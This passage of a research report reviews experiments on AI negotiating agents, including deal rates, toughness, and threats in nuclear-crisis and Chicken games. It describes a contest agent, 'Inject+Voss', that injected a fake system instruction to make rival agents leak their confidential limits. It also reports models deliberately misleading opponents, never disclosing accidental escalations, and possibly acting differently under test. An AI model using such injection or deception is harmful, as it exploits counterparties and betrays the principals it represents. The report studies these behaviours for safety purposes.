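The answer for the owner is less certain, because it changes if payment often fails to prevent the harm. Suppose that, in the illustration, one in ten targets that pay still suffers the full harm of 40. Yielding then costs 14 on average instead of 10, so refusal has to deter only 42 percent of threats, which is within the estimated range of 39 to 47 percent.

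An owner whose agent mostly faces small threats could also gain from refusing. If a supplier demands an extra $1,000 and a refusal would cost the owner $1,500 on average, even the low estimate of deterrence for 2001–2013 is enough to make refusing worthwhile. If a refusal would cost $5,000 on average, refusing would have to deter 80 percent of such demands to break even.

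## How often AI negotiators fail to reach a deal

Most experiments with AI negotiators involve ordinary sales and contracts, where the only penalty for refusing is losing the deal. These experiments can't show how often refusal leads to punishment, but they can measure the loss from failing to agree fairly directly.

### The MIT competition

The largest experiment began in February 2025 as a contest in which Michelle Vaccaro and Jared Curhan of MIT, with several colleagues, invited people to write instructions for an AI negotiator. People from more than 40 countries took part, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so the agents differed only in their instructions. In each exercise, every agent negotiated with every other agent twice, once in each role. In the first round, 254 agents haggled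 over a used table. In the final, 197 agents negotiated the price of a chair, a job contract and a rental contract.

| Exercise | Negotiations | Average deal rate | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 64,262 | 75% | 9–96% |
| Chair | 38,612 | 68% | 40–86% |
| Job contract | 38,612 | 69% | 44–84% |
| Rental contract | 38,612 | 63% | 39–87% |

About 30 percent of the negotiations therefore ended without a deal. We can work out what this cost from the organisers' scoring. Each agent had an outside price it could get elsewhere, such as a used-furniture store's price for the same item, and its gain was the difference between that price and the agreed one. The buyer's and seller's gains from a sale therefore add up to the gap between their outside prices. Agents gained an average of $37 per table negotiation, counting failures as zero, so each pair gained about $75. Since 75 percent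 of pairs made a deal, a completed sale must have been worth about $100 to the pair. The same calculation gives about $81 for the chair. Across all negotiations, impasses therefore cost each pair an average of $25 for the table and $26 for the chair.

In the contract exercises, agents earned points on several issues, and each received 500 points if the talks failed. When they agreed on a job contract, the two sides earned about 4,290 points in total, 3,290 more than if the talks failed. Because 31 percent of talks failed, the two sides together lost an average of about 1,020 points per negotiation. For the rental contract, the average loss was about 1,650 points.

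All of these failures were wasteful, because every pair faced the same outside options and a deal that suited both sides was always available. The AI agents lost 25 to 37 percent of the possible gains, compared with 17 to 23 percent for the American car dealers in Larsen's study.

Completed contracts hardly differed in joint value, so the average joint value of an agent's negotiations depended almost entirely on how often it reached a deal. If a job contract always adds 3,290 points to what the two sides would get without one, an agent that closes 44 percent of its negotiations should average about 2,450 joint points per negotiation, and one that closes 84 percent should average about 3,760. The organisers recorded a lowest average of 2,457 and a highest of 3,772.

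### What toughness cost

The organisers had another OpenAI model, GPT-4.5, score each set of instructions from 0 to 100 separately for warmth and dominance, so the same instructions could score high on both. Warm instructions told the agent to be friendly and show empathy. Dominant ones told it to push for its own interests, for instance by opening with an ambitious demand or reminding the other side that it had alternatives.

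Warmer agents reached more deals. By a rough calculation from the organisers' results, ten more points of warmth was associated with a deal rate about 4 percentage points higher in the table exercise and about 2 points higher in the other three exercises. Dominance had no statistically significant effect on the deal rate in any of the four. The next table shows how an agent's own gain changed with ten more points of each trait. Figures in brackets are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

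| | Table | Chair | Job contract | Rental contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, per completed deal | −$1.20 | (−$0.20) | −7 points | −18 points |
| Warmth, per negotiation | +$1.20 | +$0.60 | +22 points | +45 points |
| Dominance, per completed deal | (+$0.10) | +$0.80 | +6 points | (+2 points) |
| Dominance, per negotiation | (−$0.20) | +$0.60 | (+5 points) | (−3 points) |

Warm agents usually got slightly less from each deal, but they gained more overall because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got more from each deal in two of the four exercises, but when failed negotiations were included, this clearly raised their average gain only in the chair exercise.

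Moderate assertiveness therefore seems to do little harm, but a hard-line policy may do more, because a hard-line agent can't retreat from an ambitious opening demand as a moderately assertive one can. The contest didn't measure refusal to concede as a separate trait, so the best evidence on it comes from extreme cases. One entrant named an agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. MIT Sloan reports that other agents routinely walked away from it, and that it struggled to gain much for itself because it reached impasse so often. Walsh, in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, likewise describes aggressive agents that sometimes secured strong terms but were more likely to end up without a deal.

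In the table exercise, one agent closed only 9 percent of its negotiations. Even if it had taken the entire $100 in every deal, it would have averaged $9 per negotiation, while the average agent made $37. To match that average, an agent that took everything would have to close 37 percent of its negotiations.

Milder toughness can benefit an agent's owner while reducing the two sides' combined gains. A completed chair sale gives each side about $40, and the average deal rate is 68 percent. Suppose a tougher agent gets $44 per sale and leaves the other side $36. Its owner gains as long as the deal rate stays above about 62 percent. At 62 percent, the owner breaks even and the other side loses about $5 per negotiation compared with facing an average agent.

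Entrants seem to have expected toughness to work better than it did. Among those who competed in both rounds, the 157 who can be compared made their agents less warm and more dominant, on average, after seeing their first-round results. The organisers suggest that competitive pressure may explain the change.

Warmth itself may not have caused the extra deals, because entrants chose their own wording and those who wrote friendly instructions may also have told their agents to compromise. Warmth and dominance together explained only about 1 percent or less of the variation in agents' gains.

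An agent can be friendly and still bargain hard. The instructions for an agent called "Therapist 2.0" told it to build rapport above everything else, then use what it learned to get as much value as it could. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value. Before each negotiation, the overall winner, "NegoMate", worked out its priorities and the point at which it should walk away. It was near the top for joint value, which in these exercises means it rarely failed to reach a deal. An agent can therefore have a firm limit without causing many impasses if it sets the limit at what a deal is really worth to its owner and bargains flexibly above it.

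Another successful agent, "Inject+Voss", asked for the other side's limit instead of guessing it. It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking the opposing agent to list its offers, from its opening one to its best and final one, and promising that the answer would stay hidden. Many agents complied, and Inject+Voss then pressed for terms close to what they had revealed. This kind of firmness need not destroy much value, because an agent that knows the other side's limit can demand nearly all the gains from a deal without asking for more than the other side will accept. These disclosures also show that an owner can't count on an AI agent to keep its limit private.

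Curhan adds that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, since that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. A dominant buyer's hard-line agent could then have few impasses. In the contest, however, both sides had other options.

### When nobody asks the agents to be tough

The instructions and the setting, rather than the model, seem to explain much of the failure rate in the competition. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) used much more neutral instructions and found that AI agents almost always reached a deal. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba on a supply contract. The seller makes a product for 30 per unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40. The two sides take turns proposing a quantity and a total payment for up to ten rounds, and both get nothing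 without a deal.

In the core experiment, each model bargained with a copy of itself 240 times, for a total of 2,160 negotiations. Liang and Xu compared the results with a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which perfectly rational bargainers draw the right conclusions from each other's offers and play their best strategy at every point. In the last column of the next table, a deal is worth less the more rounds it took.

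| | Deals reached | Average rounds | Share of possible surplus | Share after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most capable models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All models | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Rational bargainers | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

Of the 2,160 negotiations, 24 ended without a deal, and 23 of those involved baseline models. The most capable models reached a deal in all 720 attempts.

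Given the costs, the resale price and the spread of demand, the best possible contract is worth about 2,160 to the two sides combined when demand is high and about 960 when it is low. Talks failed 0.5 percent of the time when demand was high and 1.8 percent when it was low. The two sides therefore lost an average of about 14 per negotiation to failed talks, less than 1 percent of the possible surplus. They lost more, about 3.5 percent, by agreeing on the wrong quantity.

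Delay caused a far larger loss on paper, another 29 percent. This figure depends on the agents' instructions, under which each extra round would reduce the value of a deal to their side by between 10 and 60 percent. Real exchanges between AI agents take seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the calculation as a stress test rather than an estimate of what delay costs a company. If delay costs a company almost nothing, the 95.4 percent figure is the relevant one.

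GPT-4o-mini took part in both studies. In the competition, it failed to reach a deal 25 to 37 percent of the time, depending on the exercise. In the supply-chain experiment, it was one of three baseline models, so even if all 23 of their failures were its own, it failed less than 10 percent of the time. The competition instructions, which people wrote to win, probably account for some of the gap. Agents in the supply-chain experiment also lost more by walking away because, unlike those in the competition, they had nothing to fall back on.

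Judging by these results, copies of an ordinary model don't deadlock when they negotiate with each other, at least when no one has told them to stand firm. This bears on the worry that copies of an agent will refuse to yield to each other.

Liang and Xu varied one setting that resembles toughness, a number for each side's patience, and told both sides both numbers. These numbers explained 90 percent of the variation that the experimental conditions produced in how the surplus was split. A company can set its agent's number freely, regardless of how much it actually loses from delay, but the best number depends on the model and on whether the agent is buying or selling.

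When both companies choose patience, the talks take longer and seem to fail more often. Pairs in which both sides were patient needed an average of 3.39 rounds, compared with 2.63 to 3.09 for the other combinations. They made up a quarter of the negotiations but about 11 of the 24 failures, though with so few failures that difference could be due to chance. Even in these pairs, 98 percent of negotiations ended in a deal, so patience is a form of toughness that loses far fewer deals than refusing to move.

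When Liang and Xu paired the most capable models from different companies, swapping the buyer and seller roles shifted 7 to 18 percent of the surplus from one side to the other. These shifts are transfers, so they do not reduce the total surplus.

### Why a high deal rate can be a bad sign

An agent that accepted every offer would never cause an impasse, but it would also accept offers that lose money. In the supply-chain experiment, baseline models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, even though they were instructed to reject such offers. The share was 0.6 percent for the middle tier and zero for the most capable models. The deal rate includes these contracts as successes.

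Something similar probably happened in the competition. Gains from completed table sales averaged about $50 per agent, with a standard deviation of about $63. If both sides had always done at least as well as their outside option, every gain would have been between $0 and about $100, and the standard deviation could not have exceeded about $50. So either some agents accepted prices worse than their outside option, or some recorded prices are wrong.

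A contract that loses money for one side may still benefit the two sides overall, if the other gains more than the first loses. But an agent's owner is better off if the agent refuses a contract that loses the owner money. An agent doesn't have to be hard-line to do this. Liang and Xu recommend automatically checking whether a contract is profitable, which would stop an agent from accepting a loss but still let it make another offer.

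Real negotiators also face cases where no deal is worthwhile for both sides, and walking away is then the right result. Neither experiment included such cases, but they are common when each side keeps its limit private, as in the double auction described earlier.

As a made-up example, suppose an agent enters 100 negotiations. In 60 of them, a deal would bring the two sides a total gain of 10. In the other 40, the seller values the good more than the buyer does, so any deal would bring them a total loss of 5.

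| Agent | Worthwhile deals made | Harmful deals made | Deal rate | Worthwhile deals missed | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 58 | 30 | 88% | 2 | 430 |
| Careful | 57 | 0 | 57% | 3 | 570 |
| Hard-line | 30 | 0 | 30% | 30 | 300 |

The careful agent's deal rate is closer to the hard-line agent's than to the eager agent's. But the careful agent misses only one more worthwhile deal than the eager agent, and it produces the largest joint gain. To tell the careful agent from the hard-line one, a researcher has to know the worst terms each side would accept and count failures only where a deal could have benefited both. In this example, the careful agent fails in 5 percent of those cases and the hard-line agent in 50 percent.

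Rejected offers are an even worse guide to an agent's losses than failed negotiations are. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compares 216 people, several language models and custom-built statistical agents in bargaining games with more than two players. The statistical agents made aggressive proposals that were often rejected, but they obtained more surplus than the people or the language models, which proposed more conservatively. A rejection does little harm if the agent can try again with a better offer or a different partner. A hard-line agent that won't change its aggressive proposal gives up the chance to make a better offer.

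### Missed deals and missing records

Some apparent impasses may be recording errors. AI agents negotiate in ordinary language, so software has to determine from each conversation whether the two sides agreed and on what terms. If the software misses an acceptance because the agent worded it unusually, it records a successful negotiation as a failure.

Liang and Xu used GPT-4o-mini to extract the terms from each conversation, with a simple rule as a fallback. To check the extraction, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from another company, repeat it on 300 cases, including all 24 failures. The two models always agreed on whether there was a deal. They disagreed about the payment in one case, in which an agent had given the price per unit instead of the total. A search of the remaining records found three more such mistakes, and correcting all four hardly changed the results.

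Such checks matter most when failures are rare. If software had missed a deal in eight of the 24 failed negotiations, the true failure rate would be 0.7 percent instead of 1.1, a third lower. Eight mistakes among the roughly 55,000 failures in the competition would make no visible difference to the rate. Mistakes that affect one model more than others can be more misleading. If the software misreads 2 percent of a model's deals as failures because of how that model phrases an acceptance, a model that never fails will appear to fail 2 percent of the time.

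The measured failure rate also depends on the time limit. All 24 failed negotiations in the supply-chain experiment reached the ten-round limit, so some might have ended in a deal if the agents had been able to continue. A tighter limit would have produced more failures, since even the most capable models needed more than three rounds on average. The limit matters especially when one agent takes a hard line, because a flexible counterpart may accept its demand eventually but not before a short deadline.

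## How AI agents behave when threatened

In some experiments, language models can attack each other, so an agent that refuses to yield risks more than losing a deal. The most detailed of these experiments simulates a nuclear crisis.

### A nuclear crisis between language models

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models met in six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state has more warheads and the other has the larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. In every turn, both models go through the same steps:

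1. Each assesses the situation and how far it can believe its opponent.
2. It predicts the opponent's next move.
3. It announces what it intends to do, and may add a threat of the form "if you do this, we will do that".
4. It privately chooses one of 30 actions, which need not match the announcement.
5. The simulation carries out both actions at once. The side that chose the more forceful one gains territory in proportion to the gap, and fighting wears down the forces of both.

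The actions range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the other side's capital and population. Eight are concessions, the smallest of which is a symbolic gesture of restraint. A side wins outright if its lead in territory reaches 5 points. Otherwise, the side ahead at the end wins. Nine games had no deadline apart from a 40-turn limit, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns.

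No model chose any of the eight concessions in any game, though models that were losing sometimes used less force. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had been before the crisis, which made up about 7 percent of the models' choices.

Threats rarely made the other side back off. Payne counted 268 nuclear-level actions, the mildest being an announcement that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of them, and after 18 percent of those at or above the level of a limited nuclear strike, although his appendix lists 4 cases out of 28, or 14 percent, for the latter. Opponents also de-escalated on the turn after 77 of 285 explicit conditional threats (27 percent). De-escalation here means only that the opponent chose a less violent action, not that it yielded to a demand.

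It is hard to tell from these figures whether the threats had any effect, because Payne doesn't report how often opponents de-escalated without being threatened. If they did so a quarter of the time anyway, the threats achieved nothing. The figures also mostly reflect GPT-5.2, which made 241 of the 285 conditional threats and often failed to act on them. But Claude made 34 and tended to follow through, and its opponents de-escalated only slightly more often, 29 percent of the time.

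### How the restrained model fared

GPT-5.2 used much less force than its rivals in the games without a deadline and lost all of them. It won most of the games with a deadline. The table leaves out games between copies of the same model.

| | Won and lost without a deadline | Won and lost with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

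In one deadline game, the side holding more territory after 15 turns would win the rights to a mineral deposit. GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, reasoned that it was otherwise certain to lose, launched a limited nuclear strike and won. In another deadline game, Claude led by nearly 4 points on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign that its resolve was weakening. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's major cities and won.

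Defenders of hard-line agents can cite GPT-5.2's four losses. Its rivals came to expect that it would answer force with less force, so they kept pressing. Payne writes that it had earned a reputation for passivity, and its results improved only when it began to escalate.

Critics can reply that refusing didn't stop the threats. In the opening illustration, threateners stop making threats once they expect refusal more than 56 percent of the time. Here at least 73 percent of conditional threats failed, but the models kept making them. Announcing a threat carried no penalty, and the models were instructed to state their resolve every turn.

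The games between copies also support the critics. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns, never went further than hinting at nuclear weapons, and finished within half a point of each other. Two copies of Claude had crossed the nuclear threshold by the fourth turn, and their game was over by the seventh. Two copies of Gemini crossed it in the first turn. Each model played only one such game, and the scenarios differed, but this is the pattern one would expect in Chicken, where a player who holds back loses to one who stands firm, and little damage results when both hold back.

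### How much the simulation can show

The scoring makes it less surprising that nobody conceded. A side that concedes loses territory and gets nothing in return, because no settlement can leave both sides better off. A win after a nuclear strike counts as much as a win by diplomacy. The more forceful side also gains territory whether or not its opponent gives way, which is how GPT-5.2 could win by threatening Claude's cities. ScamCo, by contrast, gets money from David only if he pays.

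The scenarios also encouraged firmness. According to one, allies would defect if the leaders looked weak. According to another, defeat would destroy the leaders' political system, and they had to consider "all options".

Payne acknowledges that the effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate, because the four scenarios with time limits contained other reasons to escalate, such as intelligence that the enemy was about to launch a first strike.

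The number of games is small as well. GPT-5.2 won six of its 12 games against other models, and all six wins came in the eight games with deadlines. If deadlines made no difference, that would happen about 3 percent of the time. This is fairly strong evidence that something changed, but GPT-5.2 also had easier opponents in the deadline games. Five of those eight were against Gemini, the weakest player overall, compared with one of the four without a deadline. Against Claude alone, GPT-5.2 went 0–3 without deadlines and 3–0 with them, which would happen by chance one time in 20.

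Three games reached full nuclear war. Gemini chose it deliberately in one. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action, which the simulation's accident rule escalated to full nuclear war. Under that rule, a nuclear-level action has a 5 to 15 percent chance of turning into a more violent one, and only the side responsible learns that this was unintended. These two wars are therefore weak evidence of what GPT-5.2 was willing to do. They do show how accidents can add to the danger of standing firm, since a model that stays well below the nuclear level runs no such risk. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and no model ever told its opponent that an escalation had been a mistake.

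### Attack or wait

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, used a much simpler game in which copies of the same model face each other. In each period, every agent either attacks or waits, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are attacking while the other waits, peace, mutual attack, and waiting while the other attacks. Chupilkin ran 320 games, 20 for each combination of model and rules. The table gives the percentage that ended in war.

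| | Basic game | Three agents instead of two | Agents know there are ten periods | Agents can send messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |

Every game ran for at most ten periods, so only the agents' knowledge of the end changed in the third column. This supports Payne's finding about deadlines without the confusion caused by his different scenarios. But GPT-5.2 often waited until the deadline was close in Payne's games, while 60 of Chupilkin's 80 wars with a known end began in the first period. Chupilkin's agents often reasoned backward from the last period, like the rivals in Selten's chain-store paradox, and concluded that peace could not last.

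It is less clear why the messages reduced war. Chupilkin credits them with building trust, and in some games agents proposed rules such as announcing any attack one period ahead. But agents couldn't read each other's messages until the period after they were sent, and nearly all the wars began in the first period, both with messages (33 of 34) and without (51 of 52). Most of the reduction must therefore have come before any agent had read a message. Perhaps being able to send messages, or having to write one, made the agents expect cooperation.

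This game has no demands and no way to concede, so an attack in it is not an executed threat. It measures how often agents attack because they fear the other will strike first or hope to strike first themselves, even though both prefer peace to mutual attack. In the basic game, only one agent attacked in 25 of the 52 wars, and both attacked in the other 27. When agents could send messages, only one agent attacked in most of the remaining wars.

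### Language models play Chicken

Models often yield in Chicken, but some almost never do. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) tested ten openly available models, with 300 single-round games per pairing. The version of IBM's Granite model with 8 billion parameters stood firm in 96 percent of rounds, while the versions with 3 billion and 30 billion never stood firm.

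The two Granite models that always yielded had the highest average scores of the ten models, 87.5 and 87.3 out of 100. The one model that nearly always stood firm had the lowest, 69.6. Standing firm scores 100 if the opponent yields and 0 if the two collide. This model's opponents must therefore have yielded in about 70 percent of rounds. Compared with yielding, it lost more points in the collisions than it gained in the rounds it won.

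In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told models how similar their opponent was to them, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. In Chicken, the score affected the models' choices mostly when it was low. Some of their written reasoning suggests why. In games generally, the models often treated the score as the chance that the opponent would make the same choice as they did, and a few assumed that the opponent would otherwise do the opposite.

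In the Chicken example from earlier in this report, an agent that reasons this way expects 2 + 3*s* from yielding and 8 − 18*s* from standing firm, where *s* is the similarity score. It therefore expects to do better by standing firm only when *s* is below about 29 percent. But if two such agents both learn that their similarity is 10 percent, both stand firm and each get −10. Telling agents that they think differently could therefore cause a conflict that each expects to avoid.

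### Why some agents are so much firmer than others

Whether a cautious agent yields or escalates depends partly on which outcome is worst in the game. In Chicken, the worst outcome is a collision, so a cautious agent yields. In Chupilkin's game, it is being attacked while waiting, so a cautious agent attacks, and GPT-5 gave this reason in its private notes. In Payne's simulation, the side that uses less force loses ground, so caution can also mean escalation. A model that tries to avoid the worst case could therefore appear unyielding in one experiment and compliant in another.

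But the rules can't explain why models differ within a game. In Chupilkin's basic game, Claude Sonnet never went to war and GPT-5 nearly always did. Payne suspects that OpenAI's training, in which human raters reward answers they consider harmless, made GPT-5.2 restrained unless defeat was imminent, but he says nobody outside the company can confirm this. The Granite results show that even models from the same family can behave in opposite ways.

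A model's behavior in one game may not carry over to another. Claude was the most peaceful model in Chupilkin's games but dominated Payne's open-ended games by escalating. GPT-5 was the most warlike model in Chupilkin's games, while GPT-5.2 was the most restrained in Payne's when there was no deadline. The comparison is imperfect because the model versions differ, but it is evidence against ranking developers' models by firmness.

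How often models choose nuclear options also depends on the wording and context of the question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with single questions about what a state should do in a crisis. Depending on the model, 8 to 23 percent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use. In Payne's games, at least 40 percent of all choices were at the nuclear level, although his count includes milder steps such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In the benchmark, seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when the state was North Korea. Three models chose them more often when told that the state's survival was in danger and that a nuclear strike was possible.

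According to Jensen and colleagues, other research found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne ran all his simulations in English.

Some of the apparent differences are noise. When Jensen and colleagues asked each crisis question five times and shuffled the order of the options, all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the questions. Mammadli and colleagues estimate that it takes about 150 runs to compare models reliably in games like theirs. Kundu and colleagues collected ten answers for each decision, so a model that stands firm one time in ten has a 35 percent chance of appearing to always yield.

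### Can games predict what deployed agents will do?

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Elena Tilli argues that toy games are weak evidence about how advanced agents will behave in the real world. She gives several reasons:

- Simple games leave out too much, but in complicated ones it is hard to separate a willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability.
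- Small changes in framing can change a model's behaviour, and models have probably seen the classic games in their training text.
- Current models are not very good at pursuing goals, so an agent may cooperate because it is incompetent rather than because it is safe.
- A model may recognise that it is in a test and behave differently.

Payne's and Chupilkin's results support her point about framing. GPT-5.2 looked safe until it had a deadline, and Claude Sonnet went from no wars to war in every game once it was told when the game would end. Her point about goals probably applies less to recent models, since those in Payne's games predicted their opponents' moves and sometimes deliberately misled them. But GPT-5.2 often described correctly how its rivals were exploiting its restraint and still didn't change course, which could be a settled preference for avoiding escalation or a failure to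 act on its own analysis. A purchasing agent with either trait would seem equally mild in a test but might behave very differently after an upgrade.

The games can still show what makes conflict more likely, even if the rates of conflict don't apply in other settings. Adding a third agent increased the number of wars for all of the four models Chupilkin tested, although they started from very different levels. Such a result can help an owner learn whether a deadline makes an agent more aggressive, but not how often the agent will refuse a supplier's demand.

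Tilli proposes measuring separate properties of an agent instead of its behaviour in a whole scenario. Researchers would study how each property affects the outcome when agents interact, and also how strongly a particular agent has it. Her list includes:

- *coerciveness*: whether the agent can use threats of harm effectively;
- *exploitability*: how easily others can take advantage of it, and whether it protects itself or makes them pay for trying;
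- *credibility*: whether it can make others believe what it says it will do;
- *trustworthiness*: whether it keeps its commitments even at a cost to itself.

For many of these properties, she separates what an agent can do from what it tends to do. An agent may be able to make effective threats but rarely choose to, so testing only its ability would overstate how often it makes them.

A researcher could test exploitability with many small, realistic cases, such as a demand from a supplier or a threat of bad reviews. In some, the loss from yielding would be smaller than the expected harm from refusing, and in others it would be larger. A hard-line agent would refuse in every case, an exploitable agent would yield in every case, and an agent that compares the two would yield only when the loss from yielding is smaller. The agent would be less likely to recognise the test because no case would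 need to look like a well-known problem from game theory.

Tilli admits that researchers using this approach may leave out an important property or define it badly, and that an agent may show a property with some partners but not others. She therefore thinks simulations are useful for checking whether agents with known properties interact as predicted. She also warns that the tendencies of today's models come mainly from training them to be helpful and harmless, so studying them may teach researchers little about agents trained for other purposes.

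### Which parts of the loss formula the experiments fill in

| Quantity | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|
| Attempt rate (*a*) | Payne counted threats, but his instructions invited one every turn. |
| Chance of refusal (*r*) | It was at least 73 percent for Payne's conditional threats, and 100 percent if only a real concession counts as yielding. |
| Chance that a refusal ends in harm (*e*) | None of them measured it. |
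| Transfer (*T*) | Payne's winners took territory, but his scoring awarded it without the target's consent. |
| Harm and cost of an executed threat (*d* and *k*) | The researchers set the scores or rankings themselves. |
| Cost of preparing a threat (*c*) | Announcing a threat in Payne's games was free. |

The closest thing to a measure of *e* is how often Payne's models did what they had announced, which was about 70 percent of the time on average and 50 percent for Gemini. But these figures cover all announcements, including peaceful ones, rather than only refused threats, and in some of the mismatches the model did more harm than it had announced.

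The experiments provide even less evidence about deterrence. Rivals pressed GPT-5.2 after seeing its restraint, so the models responded to reputation, but nobody compared targets known to refuse with targets known to yield. A researcher could make that comparison with AI agents by letting threateners choose between two targets that differ only in this reputation, charging them for each threat and paying them only when the target gives in. Giving some threateners only the target that refuses would show whether refusal reduces the total number of threats or just shifts them to targets that yield.
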